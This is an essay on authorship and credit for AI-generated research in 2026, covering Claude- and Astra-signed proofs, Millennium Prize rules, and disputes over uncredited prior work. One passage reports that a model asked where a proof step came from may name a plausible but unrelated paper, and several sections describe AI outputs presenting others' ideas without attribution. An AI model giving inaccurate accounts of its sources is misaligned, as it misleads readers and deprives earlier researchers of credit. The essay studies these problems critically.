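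Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 agents. By Anthropic's account, its staff did little more than encourage the model to keep going. If so, no employee supplied the idea or chose the paper's question, and a human byline would have been hard to justify.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the decades-old invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

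With Claude in the byline, readers know where the argument came from, but not whom to ask if they don't understand a step. They could ask the public version of Claude, but a different, internal model found the argument. The researchers who confirmed the proof could answer for it. If Anthropic named them as guarantors, in Habgood-Coote's sense, and Claude as the contributor, readers would know both. Crediting Claude also advertises Anthropic, and the Leiden Declaration objects to using mathematics for advertising.

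### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no byline in the usual sense because he posted it as Lean code on his personal website rather than releasing a traditional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

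The short note that came with the code describes in the first person, and in some detail, who did what. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes long passages from it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

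In one example Alpöge gives, the argument uses a chain of theta lifts, a construction that number theorists use to carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the length of the chain should be the square root of X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of such moments. He also says that he and Claude formalized the proof together.

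Readers would learn much less from a byline of "Alpöge and Claude" than from the note, in which Alpöge claims most of the strategy and credits the model with most of the decisive steps near the end. They still have to take his word for it. He works for Anthropic, which benefits from praise of Claude, but claiming more of the work for himself could help his own reputation. A log of the sessions would let others check his account, as Eric Vergo's did for a much smaller proof in PrimeNumberTheorem+.

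With no byline to copy, people have credited the proof in different ways. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) credits Claude in its headline but quotes a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities that calls it "Alpöge's proof". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) names both. The joint name seems the fairest of these if Alpöge's note is accurate. Torres also reports that *Quanta*'s Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

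### People sign and credit the model with the ideas

On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the least total weight. The algorithm is deterministic (it makes no random choices) and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song signed the paper themselves, wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and named the model as OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Scott Aaronson quotes the passage in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) and reports that the three described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

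This arrangement keeps the usual byline and explains in the text where the ideas came from. Readers have three people who can answer questions, and the disclosure makes clear that those people did not invent the algorithm. But because the three say that their intellectual intervention was minimal, a strict referee could object that they fail the ACM's test of a substantial contribution. Simplifying a difficult proof may well pass that test, though the ACM's examples are conceiving, designing and analysing a study.

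OpenAI's staff did similar work on papers that the company released in August, and concluded that it did not make them authors.

### OpenAI's argument against human names

The August release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presents ten results from an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. They include better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebraic object determines the group it came from. OpenAI estimates that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computation at an existing model's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean.

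OpenAI also says in the release that a byline should honestly reflect how a result came about, and that putting human names on a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of "genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI's employees helped write up and formalize the proofs and take responsibility for their correctness, but the company attributes the mathematical arguments to its system.

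The claim about the system's contribution is straightforward, because anyone who read only the byline would credit the signers with ideas they didn't have. OpenAI doesn't explain the claim about human work, but presumably it means that if people can sign proofs they only tidied up, a signature on any paper becomes weaker evidence that someone thought hard about the problem. That should worry a student whose years of work look the same on a CV as a paper someone else produced in an afternoon with a chatbot.

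But the argument only shows that people shouldn't pretend to have found the proof. Khanna, Putterman and Song signed their paper without misleading anyone who reads their disclosure. The argument also doesn't show that the company should sign. OpenAI attributes the arguments to its system, so a byline based only on the source of the ideas would name Astra. Listing the company makes more sense as credit for building the model, which was the reason Bubeck gave in May.

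Writing on Silicon Reckoner, Michael Harris reports that a fellow author of the Leiden Declaration called it "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's team to take all the responsibility and no credit. The arrangement is odd because OpenAI's employees accept the responsibility that normally comes with credit but give the credit to a system the company owns, so the company loses nothing by their modesty.

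One of Harris's readers turned the point into a test. Whoever takes credit for the good parts of a publication should take the blame for the bad parts, so a company that wants credit for its software's best outputs should also accept liability for the harm its other outputs do. The reader doubted that AI companies would agree. OpenAI's promise covers only the correctness of these ten proofs, which is the easiest part to guarantee once Lean has checked them. It doesn't mention citations, and Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians soon accused the company of misconduct over its citations.

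Fortnow's commenter made an accusation of marketing in May that also applies to the August statement, since a proof without human names demonstrates the product better than one with a professor's name on it. An argument that serves a company's interests can still be correct, though. Gowers, who had no such interest, had also concluded that no human should get credit for solving the unit distance problem. Harris tested OpenAI's statement with Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classified the sentence about honest attribution as AI-written and the one before it, which expresses respect for the declaration's signers, as human-written. Harris says he has no opinion on how reliable Pangram is, so the result is weak evidence.

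Harris also observes that OpenAI's position contradicts the ACM's rules. Several of the ten results are in theoretical computer science, and OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish them in an ACM journal. Each author must have made a substantial intellectual contribution, but OpenAI has already said that its system generated the arguments. If editors took both the rule and the statement literally, nobody could sign these papers and the ACM could not publish them. Resnik and his co-authors foresaw the problem of papers with no eligible authors. The conflict keeps the results out of the journals that would normally referee them, though it doesn't show which side is wrong.

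Other mathematicians can still use and cite the results. In a later comment on Silicon Reckoner, Harris explained that reserving authorship for humans, or even publishing only humans' papers in journals, doesn't prevent anyone from citing the solution to the unit distance problem. If a journal publishes the paper, how citations name the author would depend on that journal. Until then, people have to cite OpenAI's paper by the name the company gave it.

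### Does releasing a model change who the author is?

OpenAI found its May and August results with models that nobody outside the company could use. Fortnow asked whether OpenAI would become a coauthor if such a model were made public and an outsider used it to answer another open question, perhaps with a single prompt. He thinks not, because a released model becomes a tool. The researcher should disclose what the model did, but its makers no longer need to sign the paper.

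The papers so far mostly fit this rule. OpenAI signed the August proofs, which came from an internal version of Astra. Three outside researchers signed the spanning tree paper, which came from a later, released version. Laboratories treat other equipment similarly. The physicists who built the ATLAS detector sign its papers, but a biologist who buys a microscope doesn't list the manufacturer as an author.

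Releasing a model doesn't change what it can do. If the same model proved the same theorem from the same prompt the day before its release and the day after, the engineers who trained it would have contributed as much to one proof as to the other. But Fortnow's rule would make their company the author of only one, so the rule can't be based on who supplied the idea.

It works better as a rule about who can answer for the result. Before a model is released, only the company can choose what to run, see the failed attempts and repeat the experiment. After release, an outsider decides what to ask, sees the answer and takes the risk of publishing it. Fortnow doesn't discuss outsiders who get early access to an unreleased model. Under a responsibility test, these outsiders could sign alone only if the company let them keep and share the full record of what the model did.

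One paper has gone against Fortnow's rule. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recount in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that in February 2026 four theoretical physicists who had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively added Kevin Weil of OpenAI to their byline "on behalf of" the model. Anyone could pay to use ChatGPT 5.2, so by Fortnow's standard the four should have signed alone and disclosed their use of it. Naming a person in the model's place gives journals someone to contact, but the ICMJE's criteria require a contribution from the person named, and Weil would meet them only through his own work.

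A company that stays out of the byline may still get most of the public recognition. In August two undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology and a few fellow students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits to run a "Mathathon", where 100 teams would use AI to work on open conjectures. Anthropic agreed and OpenAI pledged the same amount, Kakaes reported. Several thousand people signed an open letter against the event, warning among other things that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, Anthropic and the organizers agreed to end their partnership, and the students changed the task to finding new proofs of old results.

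Fortnow's rule would have given the students sole authorship of anything they proved, but the letter's signatories feared that this would not be enough. They had reason to, because a company can announce a result, name its model in the headline and reach far more people than the paper does.

### Who could win a Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the conditions, which the institute adopted in September 2018. They don't mention AI. According to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the document is complete and the institute will give no further guidance on how the conditions apply.

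A solution has to pass three tests before the institute will consider it:

- a "Qualifying Outlet" has published it, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute
- at least two years have passed since then
- mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it

Lean code on a personal website doesn't meet the publication condition, so the two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis prize has not started. If a journal had published the proof in early December 2026, the institute could not have awarded the prize before December 2028. Alpöge also can't submit the proof to the institute, which doesn't accept submissions.

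The publication condition means that journals' authorship policies affect who can win. Most journals that might qualify won't accept an AI system as an author, so a solution signed only by Claude would need human signatories to appear in one. But the institute can relax its requirements for an outlet, including refereeing and a named editorial board, if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. A proof checked in Lean is an obvious candidate for this exception.

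Separate rules determine who receives the money. The institute may give a prize to "one person", or divide it among several solvers "or their heirs". American law often counts a company as a person, so that word alone might not exclude OpenAI, but the mention of heirs suggests that the drafters had human beings in mind. A model is neither a legal person nor a human being. Alpöge is eligible as a person, since the rules exclude only people with certain connections to the institute. But they don't define a solver, or specify whether that includes someone who guided a model to the right setting before it overtook him.

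The institute has sole discretion over such questions. If it can't decide to whom a solution should be attributed, it may award no prize. It could also award none if it decided that a problem had been solved, but not by an eligible person. It keeps its deliberations private for 50 years unless its boards agree otherwise, and it doesn't explain its decisions, so mathematicians may never learn how it weighed a model's contribution.

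The Clay Mathematics Institute commented on the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and named Alpöge as the person who had announced that a proof existed, without saying who found it. The institute acknowledged that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but it considers the principles behind them, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still valid.

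The long wait is usually for checking that a proof is correct, and Lean has done that. Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page working guide to it, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The version of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright. The institute counts publications by independent researchers, conferences, awards and any other sign of consensus as evidence of general acceptance. Most of these depend on people who have studied the proof, and those people could have a better claim to recognition than anyone expected when the rules were written. But the rules provide only for solvers, not for people who explain a solution.

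In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford says the aim should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. The institute could pursue most of its own aims even if AI made the discoveries. It created the prizes partly to show the public that mathematics has important open problems and to encourage work on the hardest ones, and neither purpose requires a human winner. It also wanted to recognize historic achievements, which is harder when a model made them.

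In its rules, the institute also promises to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody had already published. It can mention those insights in the citation or recommend adding their author to the award. For an AI proof, this provision may matter more than the byline. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof, as Mowshowitz describes it, begins with an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October. If the institute judged the announced result crucial, it would have to decide whether a company that signs its papers "OpenAI" can share the prize as an author.

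## AI results that left out earlier human work

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results under its name alone, and its staff took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. Within days, mathematicians said that two of the results used ideas from recent papers without properly crediting the people who wrote them. The next month, biologists objected to a discovery that Anthropic had announced. The earlier work in that case was unpublished, which made the complaint harder to check.

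### Sphere packing and Stephen Miller's 2016 paper

The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of a space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions the best arrangement is the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Mathematicians also study spaces with a thousand or more dimensions, where a point is a list of that many numbers. These spaces are useful for sending data. If engineers use only the centres of non-overlapping balls as signals, a receiver can correct a small error by choosing the nearest centre.

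In such high dimensions nobody knows the best arrangement, so mathematicians look for an upper bound, a density that no packing can exceed, and try to lower it toward the true maximum. OpenAI's model Astra lowered the bound, breaking what Murtagh describes in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math* as a 48-year-old barrier.

According to Howlett, the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI presented as its own but that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and a collaborator. Miller says OpenAI in effect plagiarized his research. "It seems completely systematic to me," he told Howlett, "and it points to research misconduct."

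Anyone who understands both papers can check whether the argument is the same, whatever anybody's motives were. Miller's further claim, that OpenAI disregarded earlier work "in a deliberate way", is harder to establish. Two results out of ten might be a pattern. But Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge, a critic of the second result, thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute its ideas in the paper. That doesn't fit well with a policy of hiding sources, though it doesn't excuse leaving out Miller's paper.

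### A group that is not sofic

Fournier-Facio studies groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. Many groups are infinite. Around 2000, Misha Gromov and Benjamin Weiss introduced sofic groups, which can be approximated as closely as desired by shuffling finite sets of points.

More exactly, choose any finite selection of the group's operations and any margin of error ε, however small. The group is sofic if there is always some finite set of points, and some way to assign a shuffling of those points to each chosen operation, that meets two conditions:

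- If performing operation g and then h amounts to operation k, the shufflings for g and h, one after the other, agree with the shuffling for k on all but a fraction ε of the points.
- The shufflings for two different operations disagree on all but a fraction ε of the points.

The whole numbers under addition are sofic. Place a million points around a circle and let the number 5 stand for moving every point five places along. Moving two places and then three has the same effect as moving five, and different small numbers send any given point to different places.

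Mathematicians wanted to know whether every group is sofic because sofic groups have useful properties. Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó proved that these groups satisfy two well-known conjectures, Kaplansky's on direct finiteness and Lück's on determinants, according to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network. Both conjectures would therefore have been true for all groups if every group were sofic. Astra found a group that is not sofic. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, identifies it as the invertible elements of the binary Leavitt algebra.

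The proof assumes that the group is sofic and derives a contradiction. The Rényi Institute in Budapest, where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, explains how it combines two earlier theorems with a new step:

1. If the group is sofic, finite sets of points imitate it. Joining the points that the operations connect turns each imitation into a graph, or network.
2. Kun had proved that when a group has a strong form of rigidity called Kazhdan's property (T), such a graph breaks up, after negligible changes, into expanders. An expander is a network so well connected that nobody can divide it into large parts without cutting many links.
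3. Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, had proved that if a good imitation sits on a single expander, any group that commutes with the rigid one must itself have a strong kind of finite approximation.
4. Kun's theorem gives many expanders, while the theorem he proved with Thom needs one. Astra found a way to match the separate pieces and extract a single expanding imitation from them.
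5. Astra had arranged for a copy of Thompson's group V, a famous infinite group, to be among those that the theorem constrains. V doesn't have the required approximation, so the original group can't be sofic.

The two theorems come from papers of 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio told Howlett that the announcement stunned him until he studied the proof as he would a person's work, and he and some colleagues saw how much of it came from the literature. Thom, writing on the website MathOverflow, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". These judgments are compatible, since mathematicians often earn full credit for joining two theorems that nobody had joined before. Even the Rényi Institute, which has good reason to promote Kun's share, describes the matching step as new. But a reader who doesn't know about the earlier theorems will give Astra credit for the whole argument.

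Other mathematicians soon built on the proof. According to MathWorld, Kun and Thom strengthened one of the proof's arguments, and Thom and Sandhu announced another non-sofic group, using a construction that Thom reworked from an AI-generated argument.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's original announcement, quoted that day in Willison's *1st August 2026* (2026), claimed that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". For soficity, this was true only on a narrow reading. Nobody had found a non-sofic group, but in 2019 Kun and Thom had published a large part of the route to finding one. Fournier-Facio blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the claim, not the mathematicians who prepared the paper.

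OpenAI replaced the sentence within a week and now says that each result resolves, or makes substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. A spokesperson told Howlett that the company would make small updates to the paper and was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". Those standards include citing earlier work, so this promise goes further than the one in the announcement, which covered only correctness.

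The revised announcement still doesn't mention Miller, Kun or Thom. Press releases rarely contain bibliographies, but this one has a footnote listing five papers that built on OpenAI's unit distance proof in May. It cites none of the work that OpenAI's model used. Far more people read the announcement than the paper, which is nearly 250 pages long.

In October the company announced three more results, including what it said was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain hard computations must take. This time it tried another way of publishing. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that the company had already handed the results to outside experts, whom it calls "shepherds", to complete. Specialists are more likely than a company's staff to recognize a colleague's argument, but the arrangement helps with attribution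 only if they have time to look.

### How training loses the source of an idea

Someone who borrows a lemma usually remembers where they read it, or at least that they read it somewhere, but a language model may produce the same lemma with nothing connecting it to a source.

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a program feeds it passages of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Every passage changes the same parameters, so the effects of a theorem in a 2016 paper, four papers that use it and a set of lecture notes are mixed together, and nobody labels which change came from which text. The finished model can therefore learn a technique well without any record of who invented it.

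Models can lose an author's name more easily than the method. Twenty papers may use the same argument in different notation while only a few cite the original, and the others often cite a survey instead. Later in training, if developers reward a proof based only on whether it is valid, recalling who first thought of a step does not increase the reward.

Some of a model's sources can be traced. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 by extracting such passages. A model that searches the literature while it works also leaves a log of the papers it opened, which its users can cite. There is no such record for other things a model learned during training. Asking the model afterwards where a step came from doesn't solve this, because it generates that answer by prediction too and may name a plausible paper that had nothing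 to do with the step.

When an AI result leaves out earlier human work, people have to reconstruct its sources. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, did this for the unit distance proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They write that the argument relies crucially on ideas that may be due, "at least in retrospect", to three earlier groups of authors. They could recognize the ideas because they knew the field. Recognizing an idea this way shows who had it first, but it can't show that the model got it from them.

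### Thom's private conversations with ChatGPT

Thom was also worried because he and a colleague in Dresden had used OpenAI's ChatGPT for months before the announcement to work on the matching of expanders and on extensions of his research with Kun. He emailed two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, to ask whether the conversations had been used as training data, or whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. Sellke replied in a single line that this "did not happen".

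Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom went public in September, after OpenAI made a more cautious statement in a different dispute. In that dispute, the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Thom thought he should have received the same caveat. He called Sellke's answer unjustifiably broad and, in retrospect, dishonest. OpenAI had not responded publicly to his posts by 10 September.

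The CyberSec Guru's security blog post *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* describes three ways a chat could affect a later proof. The company could include the chat in its training data. The system could retrieve the chat while working on the proof, for example through a memory feature. Or the company could train on something derived from the chat, such as users' reactions to answers, which might make a model better at a technique without storing any of the conversation. Thom points out that removing names doesn't remove the mathematics, and an unusual enough idea can identify its owner to everyone in the field.

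Sellke's answer makes most sense as a statement about retrieval, which OpenAI could check in its logs. Thom turned off training on his chats on 29 June, but the setting covers only chats after that date, and users can't see how OpenAI applies it.

Thom is suspicious mainly because Astra took the path he had taken with Kun, which surprised him because most specialists had expected a non-sofic group to come from research on quantum games. This is fairly weak evidence, since both theorems on that path were public and a model can easily try routes that people consider unpromising. A stronger reason is that he and his colleague had been talking to ChatGPT about matching expanders, the new step in Astra's proof. It matters whether they had given ChatGPT only the problem or also part of the solution. Thom hasn't claimed to have proof, but he could help clarify this by publishing the relevant conversations.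 He has asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial, which is reasonable because he can't inspect the training data himself.

### An enzyme system that a Copenhagen team had studied

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's biology group and reported a finding that the company said Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, spent 21 hours searching a database of genetic sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from RNA. The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

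One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. Next to a known enzyme, the agents found a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. This interested biologists because CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its scientists found that the repeats appear as separate RNA molecules during an infection, but they don't know what the system does and haven't shown that the enzyme is active.

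Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team already knew about the discovery. He told The New York Times, in a story that also ran as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) gives more of his account. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known of the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. It used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team told Claude.

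Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. This denial is more specific than the one Thom received, but outsiders can't verify it either. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

By October his complaint had shifted. Hunt (2026) quotes him in the CNN story *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* as saying of the two teams' work, "It is essentially the same finding." He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, which he said he couldn't demonstrate. He thought it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the company suggested.

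Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, partly supports him. It describes a search that ran without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The announcement had limited the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Anthropic signs its mathematics papers with Claude's name, but six employees signed this report, which mentions the AI agents in its title and not its byline. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six are senior molecular biologists.

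The evidence on the repeats favours Anthropic. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude noticing them while it read the raw sequence. One agent wrote that it could see them "by eye". Anyone who examines the right stretch of DNA can see the pattern, so two teams could easily have found it separately. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us" know about these systems. If so, Claude did not need Mestre's drafts, but the discovery was also less new than Anthropic made it sound.

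Priority usually goes to whoever publishes first, in this case Anthropic. Some biologists doubt that either team has made the important discovery yet. A widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

### Plagiarism, rediscovery and missed citation

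Under American federal rules for publicly funded research, plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, results or words without giving appropriate credit. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Independent rediscovery means reaching the same idea without drawing on the earlier work. A missed citation is the absence of a reference that should be there, and it can result from plagiarism, independent rediscovery or carelessness.

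If Howlett's description of the two papers is right, Miller's case is a missed citation. Whether it is also plagiarism depends on what OpenAI's staff knew and did, because a model can't have the intentions that the rules describe. If they recognized the 2016 argument and said nothing, they plagiarized it. If they never looked for its source, they could be accused of plagiarism only on the grounds of recklessness. They had some warning, because Alon and colleagues had already traced the ideas in OpenAI's previous big proof to earlier authors.

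Independent rediscovery is harder to claim for a model than for a person. Mathematicians can honestly say they had never seen a paper, but a model may have trained on most of the published literature, so nobody can assume the paper had no influence, even when the model appears to derive a step from scratch. The clearest test would be to train a similar model without the paper and see whether it still found the argument, but that would be extremely expensive. Cheaper evidence exists, though most of it is private.

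| Evidence | What it could show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, with dates | Whether the model could have learned from a particular paper or chat | The company |
| Logs of the run that found the result | Whether the system opened the paper or a user's saved chats | The company |
| The model's unedited reasoning | Whether it named a source, or tried other approaches first | The company |
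| Staff drafts and messages | Whether the people who published knew of the earlier work | The company |
| Dated notes, drafts and chats | What the earlier researchers had found, and what they told the model | The researchers |

OpenAI published a model's account of its thinking for each of the ten proofs. An account written afterward is weaker evidence than the original reasoning, and even the original might include a step without its source. An outside examiner trusted by both sides to keep their material confidential could compare Thom's chats or Mestre's drafts with the companies' records.

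Authors can correct a missed citation without this evidence. Once a reader points out the 2016 paper, they should cite it, whether the model learned the argument there or found it again. Unpublished work is different because readers have nothing to look up. When two teams reach the same result separately, the later paper can describe how its own team got there and mention the other team's work. Mestre's team can still do that, and its dated drafts would then let other biologists judge how closely the two findings match.

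## The Navier–Stokes dispute over priority and unpublished work

Andreas Thom and Mario Rodríguez Mestre worried that a company's models had learned from work the two had typed into them, but neither could prove it. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University raised the same concern about a far more famous result. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent a year on equations that describe fluids and had put their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI heard a rumour that turned out to be about them, set its newest model to work, and solved a Millennium Prize problem within five days.

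### What each side proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point and time, and p is the pressure. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the pressure, the friction between neighbouring parcels and any outside force f, such as gravity or a propeller. The number ν is the viscosity, which is larger for honey than for water. Without friction (ν = 0) these become the Euler equations.

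The Millennium problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid does this, so the equations would stop describing fluids at a singularity. Friction counteracts the formation of singularities by evening out differences in speed.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which allows four kinds of answer. Options A and B are proofs that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Options C and D require a smooth starting flow and a smooth force that together lead to a breakdown. A smooth function can be differentiated any number of times without producing a jump or kink.

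The condition on the force makes C and D hard. As OpenAI explains in *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation, and define the force f as whatever is left over. Usually f then blows up too. It stays smooth only if the terms in the equation cancel precisely enough even as they grow without limit.

| Who | Equations | Friction | Outside force |
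|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | None | Smooth |
| OpenAI | Euler | None | None |
| OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Yes | Smooth |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The fluid starts at rest, and its speed grows without bound while its total energy stays finite. Options C and D of the prize problem allow an outside force, but TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggested that the force might disqualify the result. Both sides checked their proofs in Lean. Neither found a singularity in a fluid with friction and no outside force, although Tao writes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026) that mathematicians widely expect one to exist.

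### The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both sides relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University. Most specialists had been using computers to simulate a flow that seemed to blow up, then proving that the numerical errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, introduced a method that needs no computer.

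The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a much finer ripple, placed so that the flow amplifies it. The amplified ripple then amplifies a finer one, and so on without end, so the velocity changes ever more steeply near one point. Any imbalance left in the equation at each stage becomes part of the outside force. Each stage's share of the force is smooth, but the infinite sum may not be. By 2023 the two had used this method to find a singularity in the Euler equations with a rough force, and the remaining task was to make the force smooth.

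Buckmaster and Alpöge did that for Euler and for two related equations, one of which describes fluid moving through a porous material. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, their paper on that equation with Matei Coiculescu, gives a careful account of who contributed what. It lists the techniques the three authors took from the earlier proof and the ones they added, mainly filters that remove the highest frequencies and a way to control changes in space and time together. They used Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it. Claude and Codex then wrote most of the text under their direction. Claude's first version was too complicated, and the authors simplified it, partly with ideas of their own.

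Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for this body of work, and Fefferman told *Quanta* that Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba are the heroes of the story.

OpenAI's announcement named neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. On 8 September, its Navier–Stokes paper had sixteen references, including one to earlier work by Buckmaster but none to their work. OpenAI seems to have corrected this quickly, because on 13 September *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) described the paper as placing the proof in a line of research that included theirs. By October, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* (2026) cited several of their papers and noted that they had also used one layer of fluid to amplify a finer one.

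OpenAI's Euler proof looks closer to Buckmaster and Alpöge's scheme than its Navier–Stokes proof does. The Euler proof adds a chain of ever finer waves, each amplified by the flow before it, and corrects every stage so that no outside force is needed. The Navier–Stokes proof centres on one shrinking vortex, surrounded by a ring of small pulses that cancel the part of the leftover force that would blow up. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck made nearly the opposite comparison. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he told reporters that the model had solved Euler by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

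Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make a milder version of Buckmaster's complaint against Buckmaster. They developed an approach, and people with stronger AI tools took it further. One commenter on Peter Woit's blog thought Buckmaster should have worked with them instead of "outgunning them". But their work was public, so anyone was free to build on it, and Buckmaster credited them prominently. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told *Quanta*, adding that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

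### From 15 August to 10 September

The dates of OpenAI's work are the company's own. Those of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work come from Buckmaster.

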